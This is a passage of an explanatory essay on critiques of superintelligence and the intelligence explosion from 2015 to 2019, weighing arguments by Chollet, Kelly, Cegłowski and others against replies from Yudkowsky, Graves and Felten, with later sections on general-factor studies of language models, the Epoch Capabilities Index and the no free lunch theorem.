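# Critiques of superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, 2015 to 2019, and how they fared

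## The intelligence explosion argument and the essays written against it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. It is expected to produce superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual domain. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it reached a wide public only after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Between 2015 and 2018, several well-known technologists and scientists wrote against it. Some thought only that superintelligence was very distant. Others made the stronger claim that people who predict an explosion have misunderstood what intelligence is, and that more time and better computers will not fix the mistake.

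### Good's argument and Bostrom's version

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the argument its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Bostrom's book, excerpted on Bookmate, includes this condition, but popular versions tend to omit it, and the passage quoted in organism.earth's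 *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it. Good nonetheless thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

Much of the argument follows from Good's definition of the machine as one that beats us at every intellectual task, which includes designing machines. Since this machine is the best that people could build, a better designer should be able to build a better one. But the gains could shrink with each generation. If each gain were half the previous one, every machine would improve on its predecessor, yet the total gain would never exceed twice the first. An explosion needs gains that stay steady or grow, and that come quickly, and neither condition follows from the definition.

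Bostrom's version is largely an attempt to fill that gap. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are summarized in short reference entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) defines the first as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works far more quickly. *Collective superintelligence* (Leo and Pablo) describes a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo) describes a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Someone who doubts that anything can be qualitatively more intelligent than a human has an objection to quality superintelligence, but not yet to a million copies of an ordinary mind, or to one ordinary mind running a thousand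 times faster.

Bostrom then asked how quickly a machine might pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, gives his three scenarios for this "takeoff": a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It also gives his equation for the speed of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

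Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system with a given amount of effort. At first people supply the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and the effort then grows with the system's intelligence.

If design effort rises in proportion to intelligence, the pattern of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential for as long as the fall lasts. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, with intelligence increasing by the same amount each year. If it rises more steeply than that, progress slows even though increasingly intelligent machines are doing the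 work. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff was the more likely outcome. His equation does not establish this, because he gave no unit for measuring intelligence or recalcitrance, but it does show which assumptions a sceptic could challenge.

### What the argument needs

Put together, Good's passage and Bostrom's elaboration rest on six claims.

1. Intelligence can be scaled up. It is a quantity, or near enough to one, and a machine could have far more of it than any person.
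2. It is general. The same ability serves for physics, strategy and programming, so that more of it helps nearly everywhere.
3. It works largely independently of its surroundings. Improving the brain or the program is enough, without matching changes in the body, the culture or the tools around it.
4. It can be sped up. Faster hardware gives faster thought, and faster thought gives faster results.
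5. It includes skill at designing minds, so that a sufficiently intelligent machine can improve AI.
6. The resulting loop accelerates. Each round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker, and no slow input holds it back.

These claims differ in strength, and they do not all depend on one another. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round, might still happen if the machine were a superb AI researcher but poor at most other things. The danger that worried Bostrom also does not depend wholly on recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He considered self-improvement only one input to the broader question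 of how ability grows with resources and further design work. He noted that Go-playing programs had recently improved very fast without any self-improving AI.

### The critics

An early critique came from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. In 2015 the website Edge asked a large group of intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, answered that when people see a machine do one task well, they wrongly credit it with the wider understanding that a person would have. He denied, in effect, that the machines of the day showed any general ability that could be scaled up, and he called fears of runaway AI baseless. In *A Difficult Topic*, written for the same collection, Bostrom (2015) complained that people form opinions on machine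 intelligence too quickly and that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work on superintelligence.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Sheffield who later moved to Amazon, argued in 2016 against the idea that human and machine intelligence lie on one scale. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) quantified the difference with what he called the embodiment factor, which is computing power divided by the capacity to communicate. He roughly estimated it at 10 for a desktop computer and 10^16 for a person, because the brain does an enormous amount of computation but speech conveys only about 100 bits a second. He feared unfeeling systems that already steer people's behaviour more than he feared any sentient machine.

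Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, spoke at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He doubted nearly every step of the intelligence explosion argument, especially that an AI could repeatedly rewrite itself and that intelligence belongs to single minds. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, published an essay in April 2017. Long Now, a foundation he helped to start, summarised it as an argument that superhuman AI is a myth without evidence. Kelly mainly denied that intelligence is one thing that can increase along a single line.

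Brooks returned to the subject in September of that year with *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). He complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how soon, and traced bad forecasts to seven habits of thought. He focused on how people extrapolate from present machines to future ones more than on any single premise of Good's argument.

The most systematic attack was an essay published on 27 November 2017 by François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google who had written Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. Replies from the following weeks give its title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Chollet's own site now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", a weaker claim. He denied that general intelligence exists, that a mind can grow much more capable without a matching change in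 its environment, and that self-improving systems accelerate. Yudkowsky answered him within ten days, almost paragraph by paragraph. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (Boaz, 2017). He agreed that intelligence alone does not explain the influence of outstanding people but, unlike Chollet, he thought science was speeding up because scientists keep using its results to build better tools.

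Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, brought the criticism to its largest readership in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He objected to treating intelligence as a substance that confers unlimited power, and argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which nobody can speed up just by running a program faster. Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, continued the criticism later in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that nobody knew how to program the kind of inference people use to guess the best explanation of what they see, and that forecasts of superintelligence did not account for this.

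### What AI could do in 2017

All of these critics except Larson wrote before anyone had a general-purpose AI system to examine. The most prominent demonstrations of AI at the time were in Go, a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind had first trained it on records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, was much stronger than any human player.

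Chollet and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from these programs. Chollet saw skill at Go as a typical case of machine intelligence confined to one extremely narrow task. Yudkowsky pointed out that human Go players had relied on teachers and centuries of recorded games, the sort of cultural inheritance Chollet thought indispensable, yet a self-contained program had surpassed them in three days. Both described AlphaGo Zero correctly, since it had needed no human culture to master Go and could do nothing else. Nobody could yet tell whether its way of learning would carry over to science or engineering, which lack complete rules and automatic scoring.

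The other great success was image recognition. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data, had made programs much better at this within a few years. In 2015 Brooks described a program that could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. But it could locate the baby only vaguely and probabilistically, could be fooled by a collage of baby parts, and would not have helped a robot pick the baby up. He said much the same of chess, where dozens of laptop programs outranked every human player in history but none could explain to a pupil why a move was good.

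Progress was less visible in physical work than in software. In a magazine version of his 2017 essay, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), Brooks considered a kind of physical work that forecasters expected robots to take over almost entirely. He found no robots doing that work at the time, and no realistic demonstrations of robots doing it.

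No one could point to a self-improving program, either. Cegłowski observed that recent progress had come from training relatively simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that a trained network had no obvious part to adjust to make it smarter, short of retraining it on more data. The transformer, the network design that underlies today's language models, appeared in June 2017, but its inventors presented it as a method for machine translation. No system at the time could take an arbitrary request in plain English and write an essay, a program or a proof. The critics were right that every existing AI was narrow, but concluding that no AI can be general required other arguments, which some of them, above all Chollet, tried to supply.

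### The inside view and the outside view

Most of the critics argued about intelligence and computers. Cegłowski did too, but he also gave a reason for doubt that does not depend on those arguments being right.

He first rebuilt Bostrom's case from six premises. Thinking minds exist, so intelligence is physically possible. The brain is ordinary matter, which a computer could in principle imitate. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no law of nature caps intelligence at the human level; evolution has no direct path to a motorcycle, so someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could be faster than a cheetah. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would work at electronic speed, and could redesign itself and move into the new version without years of schooling. Finally, whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

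MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), by Matthew Graves, praised this summary but corrected one point. Bostrom holds that self-improvement would help with a great many goals, not that every intelligent system will want to improve itself. Cegłowski hardly disputed the premises about physics and hardware. He objected to the premises about speed and self-improvement, and to the assumption that intelligence brings power over others. Stephen Hawking, he remarked, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also objected to two ideas that the list takes for granted, that "intelligence" names one definite thing and that it resides in individual minds.

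Objections of this sort belong to what Cegłowski called the inside view, which means judging an argument on its merits. Taking the outside view means ignoring the content and looking at who holds the belief, how they behave and what similar beliefs have led to. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour's talk you cannot find a flaw in their argument, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude from what you know about people that this is a cult. Cegłowski thought that such evidence should sometimes outweigh an argument you cannot refute. Late-night radio about alien abductions had easily persuaded him, and he borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander the idea that a person who keeps being convinced by incompatible theories should stop trusting the feeling of conviction.

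Cegłowski said that belief in superintelligence, seen from outside, is a religion. The machine is like God in being all-knowing, all-powerful and either benevolent or diabolical. There is an apocalypse, several routes to immortality, a demand to act at once, and a request for money. Even committed atheists can join without believing that a god already exists, because they expect to build one. He also thought the belief was bad for those who held it. They multiply astronomical numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other cause seems worth anyone's time, and the belief encourages rich technologists to see themselves as the heroes who must seize control first. His example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI. Meanwhile, Cegłowski complained, the same industry was building a vast surveillance apparatus and giving little thought to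 its uses.

Graves responded to the comparison by arguing that an argument's social setting does not settle its truth. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and one has to look at the arguments and the results to learn which can. Many people had mistakenly believed that they could fly, so a sceptic who went by that record alone would have been wrong about the Wright brothers. Graves accepted that an idea's odd supporters are some evidence against it, but held that this evidence loses most of its weight once one has heard the arguments for the idea. In his view, an objection that works equally well against true and false unusual claims cannot help to tell them apart. He added that even the surface appearances were not so bad, because the idea's supporters did not look like a cult when they included researchers as eminent as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

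Graves has the stronger argument about whether the claim is true, because the habits of Californian programmers have no bearing on whether a machine could design a better machine. But Cegłowski's point was partly about how to act when a claim cannot be checked. He opened his talk with the physicists of 1945, who had to make sure that an atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. They could trust their calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, and Graves conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". When a long chain of reasoning cannot be tested, the fact that similar chains have misled clever people is a fair reason to be cautious about acting on it, but not to call its conclusion incoherent. Cegłowski's separate worry about how belief in superintelligence affects an industry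 could be justified even if superintelligence were on its way.

Graves ended by listing propositions he believed and said that refuting them would bring him closer to Cegłowski's side. One, unusually definite for this debate, was that computing power can feed a self-improvement loop whose doubling time is closer to weeks than to years.

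## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased

Good and Bostrom assumed that a machine could have far more intelligence than any person, which makes sense only if intelligence is something there can be more of. Kelly's essay of April 2017 denied this. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, listed its main points in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kelly had picked out five "myths" about superhuman AI and answered each with a counter-claim:

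1. AI is not becoming "smarter than humans" at an exponential rate, because intelligence has many dimensions and the phrase therefore has no meaning.
2. AI will not acquire a general-purpose intelligence like ours, because humans do not have general-purpose minds either.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in silicon.
4. Intelligence cannot expand without limit, because its dimensions are not infinite.
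5. An exploding superintelligence would not solve most of our problems, because intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires.

Kelly argued that if intelligence had only one dimension, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. He said that science has found no such ranking, and that zoologists instead have many measures for many kinds of cognition. A writer for The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, quoted this as Kelly's main evidence that intelligence has many dimensions. The writer added that dogs read human tone and gesture better than chimpanzees do, while crows use tools in ways dogs can't, so there is little point in asking which animal is the most intelligent.

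Cegłowski complained in his Idle Words talk that nobody has defined the quantity. Depending on the context, "general intelligence" can mean reasoning as people do, designing AI, understanding human behaviour, using language well or predicting the future correctly. He distrusted the comparison with processor speed, which suggests that any sufficiently smart mind could imitate a less smart one, even if the two work differently. He argued that without a definition, we cannot tell whether intelligence can be maximised. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

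He was half joking, but trade-offs are a serious possibility. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who discussed Kelly's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, compared superintelligence to an organism that outdoes every species in its own habitat, hardier than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but no real body could have all of these traits at once. One of Hoel's readers replied that trade-offs need not limit intelligence at the human level, just as the speed of light limits every machine but still lets machines move very fast by human standards. The reader's argument is stronger. A data centre doesn't have to run on about 20 watts or fit through a birth canal, as a human brain does, so evolution's compromises are poor evidence of how intelligent a machine could be. Cegłowski himself said that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as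 a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

### Being smarter without a single scale

Felten replied that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, because it only has to outperform humans, not resemble human intelligence or grow without limit. He had no firm view on how many dimensions intelligence has, but he rejected the inference that having many would make comparisons of intelligence meaningless. He gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, and hitting accurately and with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each skill, so we can tell that they are better at playing centre field without a formula for combining the skills.

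To see how much the reply establishes, suppose three minds have scores out of ten on three abilities. We add up each mind's scores in two ways, first counting every ability equally and then counting the first ability double.

| Mind | Scores | Total, equal weights | Total, first ability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 5 | 17 | 26 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 24 |
| C | 9, 7, 8 | 24 | 33 |

B ranks above A when all three abilities have equal weight, but doubling the weight of the first puts A above B. If the other two weights stay at 1, the order flips once the first passes 4/3, so a slight disagreement about how much each ability matters is enough to reverse it. Kelly is right that there is no fact about which member of a pair like this is smarter. But C scores at least as well as A and B on every ability, so no choice of nonnegative weights can rank it below either.

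Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding the best human minds in *practically* every domain, which allows for a few exceptions. With exceptions, the ranking again depends on how the abilities are weighted, though less than one might expect. If C's second score were 5 instead of 7, C would lose to B on that ability, but B would rank higher overall only if that ability counted for more than five times as much as each of the others. A machine that beat us at nearly everything would rank above us unless the weighting rested almost entirely on its few weak points.

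A commenter on Felten's post fairly objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no agreed list for intelligence. A sceptic can always propose another ability at which people are still better. Felten expected machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another, with no single date on which they become smarter than we are.

Kelly's point is a stronger objection to claims about amounts of intelligence. The example ranks C above B, but it doesn't define what it would mean for C to be twice as intelligent as B, or for C's intelligence to double every year. Bostrom's equation for the rate of change in intelligence requires such amounts, as does any graph of an intelligence explosion. Whether intelligence can be measured this way depends on how the various abilities are related.

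### The g factor

Kelly's animals differ from one another far more than people do, and there is good evidence that different abilities go together in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give the usual average correlation between such tests as 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

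Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations. It gives each test a "loading" on each factor, which measures how closely scores on the test follow that factor. The largest factor in mental tests has positive loadings on practically all of them. It is called the g factor, and it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

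Where that percentage comes from is easiest to see in a simpler relative of the method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the leading component captures this share of the total:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, their first principal component accounts for about 50% of the variance in scores. This percentage largely restates the average correlation and does not explain why the scores are correlated.

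Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two things that people call g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern of correlations between test scores, which few researchers dispute. Psychological g is a single capacity in the mind that causes the pattern, such as Spearman's "mental energy" or the brain's processing speed. The pattern does not prove that the capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the correlations would also arise if each test drew on a sample of many small abilities. If these abilities are independent and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests share about half their abilities and their scores correlate at about 0.5, even though no ability is used in every test. Other explanations are that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, or that different tests use some of the same mental processes.

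The g factor also describes only differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to it, however important that ability is. A ranking of people by g does not show where an octopus or a computer program would belong, or how far the scale extends beyond the cleverest person. The New Atlantis writer accepted that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, but thought Kelly's argument still held, which is correct for comparisons between species.

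### Common factors in AI models

Kelly had no population of general-purpose AI systems to test. Researchers now have scores on standard tests, known as benchmarks, for thousands of large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. They can analyze these scores as they would the scores of people who took a set of mental tests. If machine abilities were independent, a model's score in mathematics would not help predict its score in history.

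Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, general knowledge and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, well above the average for people. Later studies with other models and tests found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers widely used benchmarks, *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) includes benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. The main exception is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers tests of behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

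| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | 47% |

The percentages come from slightly different methods, and Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Even so, the abilities of language models clearly do not vary independently. Three separate factors best described the results of the safety tests, which is consistent with this because those tests partly measure how a developer wants a model to behave.

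A strong common factor could arise simply because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations whatever goes on inside the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark correlations* a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields and 0.79 between those in the same field, and warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell by 15 percentage points from 74.5%. Krakauer made a similar correction, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. A large common factor remains in both cases, and the correction may be too strong because it also removes some real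 progress.

The number of further factors is less certain. Zhu notes that *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three among 29 models, while a more recent study found eight among 60. He attributes the disagreement partly to the rules researchers use to decide when to stop adding factors. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models and settled on one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. In his data, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Each group contained only seven models, so the decline is merely suggestive.

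These studies leave open whether one underlying ability drives the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, developers can raise a single ability that improves a model's performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately and the scores rise together. Benchmark results would look nearly the same in both. A faint second pattern in Epoch's data slightly favours the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models scored above their general level on tasks that involve acting on a computer and below it on vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks. The difference matters for the explosion argument because one discovery could lift every ability at once in a deep world,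 whereas in a contingent world someone has to pay for each improvement.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Since the scores move together, one number can summarise them fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to place AI models on one scale. It combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, although no model has been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method makes up for the missing scores by using benchmarks that models have in common. If one model has results on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has results on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 link all three.

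The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. It then sets the scale by fixing the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

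The formula gives each model a single capability number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in results. It also predicts a measure other than benchmark percentages, the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a human would need. The index is less accurate when models specialise. For example, it underestimated Claude models on a test of software repair and overestimated several of them on a test that uses images. Epoch AI adds that highly specialised models can receive low values despite being very capable in their own field, and that developers can inflate a model's value by training for the benchmarks.

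The index also does not measure intelligence in natural units. Its zero point is arbitrary, and the spacing between scores depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. A different curve could change those distances while leaving most of the ranking the same. Ho and colleagues report that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. This figure is useful for comparing one year with another, but it does not show that intelligence itself grew at a steady rate.

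Putting people and AI models on the same scale is a harder test of whether intelligence is a single quantity. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added nine groups of humans, from average adults to committees of experts. One scale could not fit them all, because most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The paper therefore rated every test-taker on four abilities, which predicted missing scores much better than one did. On data up to August 2026, the best models exceeded every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning but remained below the experts in solving abstract puzzles. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis required assumptions, including that experts are at least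 as good as less skilled people at everything.

This result supports Kelly on comparisons between humans and machines, and shows how Felten's criterion could work in practice. If models exceeded every human group on all four abilities, we could say they had overtaken us, at least on what these benchmarks measure, without weighing one ability against another.

### Strange intelligence, and intelligence as a summary

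*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), is the most developed recent version of Kelly's argument. They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow systems through the human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments it covers. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count or weigh them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different number. Using humans as the standard does not solve this, because it favours tasks humans happen to be good at, such as learning languages, over tasks they cannot do, such as calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads or sensing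 electric fields in water.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" when it has the pattern of strengths and weaknesses that we know from other people. They call AI "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman performance with errors that hardly any human would make, which happens because it reaches its answers in a different way. Programs that recognise images, for example, can fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments in which the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. They compare such failures to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. On their view, a bizarre mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent,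 nor does a high IQ score show that it has the other abilities the score would suggest in a person.

The philosophers make a strong case against a uniquely correct scale, and the benchmark studies do not refute it, because a common factor always depends on which tests the researchers chose. But they also rely on the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, both within and between species. The correlations are moderate among humans and high among language models, so a single number loses less information than the philosophers suggest. They also predict that machines will probably never outperform us in virtually all intellectual tasks, because we will keep some strengths as long as our minds are built differently. This does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions, since C in the example above has a different profile from B and still beats it at everything.

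Scott Alexander, the blogger whose advice on persuasive theories Cegłowski had borrowed, defended "intelligence" in Astral Codex Ten as a useful summary. He compared it to strength, citing correlations between different measures of strength. The analogy is a good one, because although we may be unable to say whether a rower is stronger than a gymnast, both are stronger than a small child, and exercise makes most people stronger in most ways. None of this requires a substance called strength. One of his readers made the same point about g, arguing that accepting g commits us to little more than certain correlations, perhaps with some common causes.

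*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so we have to break up the concept of intelligence. The same discussion includes a suggestion that the amount of computation and the efficiency of the software might take the place of g in machines. There is some evidence for such a link. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor and its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. The gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradual after that. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that the general factor rises with size far more consistently than raw benchmark scores do. Developers therefore have at least one way to raise many abilities together, whether or not those abilities amount to one thing. Another of Alexander's readers agreed that doubts about whether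 intelligence "really" exists are a bad reason to think AI cannot gain more of it, but added that this establishes only an increase over time, not an explosion.

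## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

The argument for an intelligence explosion requires that one mind be able to handle a wide range of problems. A common factor in test scores does not establish this, because it shows only that abilities rise together on the tests researchers happened to choose. In a November 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky quoted at length in his reply for MIRI, Chollet denied that general intelligence exists at all.

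Chollet cited the no free lunch theorem as proof that no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems, and inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He also wrote that every intelligent system we know is highly specialised: the AI of the day in playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories, an octopus in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubted that a newly made human brain, if placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean, would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. He concluded that if intelligence depends this closely on a body and a problem, nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone.

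### What the no free lunch theorem establishes

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of the theorem that matters for learning, which Wolpert proved in 1996. If all problems of sorting things into two classes count equally, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on examples it has not yet seen, the same as a coin toss.

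A case with three points is small enough to check in full. Each point carries a label, 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. Here is how two opposite rules perform:

| Labelling | Repeat the second label | Guess the opposite of the second label |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
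| 011 | right | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | wrong |
| Total right | 4 | 4 |

Every other rule also scores four. A rule must give a guess for each of the four pairs the learner might see (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each pair begins two of the eight labellings, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. With one success for each pair, the rule scores four out of eight. The same pairing works for any number of points, so seeing more past labels does not help.

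Now suppose that only the constant labellings, 000 and 111, ever occur. Repeating the last label is then always right, and guessing the opposite is always wrong. The world does not even have to be this tidy. If the constant labellings together have probability p, and the other six share the remainder equally, repeating the last label succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) ÷ 3

because the rule also works for two of the other six, 011 and 100. When all eight labellings are equally likely, p is 1/4 and the formula gives one half, as the theorem requires. When p is 1/2, it gives two thirds. A learner can beat chance whenever the world favours some patterns over others, provided that its own assumptions lean the same way.

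The theorem therefore depends on counting all possible worlds equally, which means assuming that the past is no guide to the future. In an example from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption misguided for any real situation. It adds that if structured worlds are more likely than unstructured ones, and we choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, we can prove that learning works.

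Goldblum and colleagues tested how far real data depart from the assumption. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. At most about one in a thousand random strings can be compressed by 11 bits or more, but the labels in real datasets compress heavily. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained computer-vision networks on them. The networks learned to predict the labels even though the tables had no spatial structure. Very different subjects evidently share some structure, which a learner biased towards simple explanations can exploit in many subjects.

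The no free lunch theorem rules out a mind that does well in every conceivable world, but the intelligence explosion argument does not depend on one. Averaged over all possible worlds, an octopus, a physicist and random guessing perform equally well, so the average does not show which can solve more of the problems that occur in ours. Nobody can prove that the world will stay orderly (the problem of induction), but specialists face that problem too, since an octopus that has learned to hunt crabs relies on crabs continuing to behave as they have.

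### Yudkowsky's ladder of predictors

In a December 2017 blog post, *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticism elsewhere in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to showing the impossibility claimed in its title. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, who predicted rapid AI progress.

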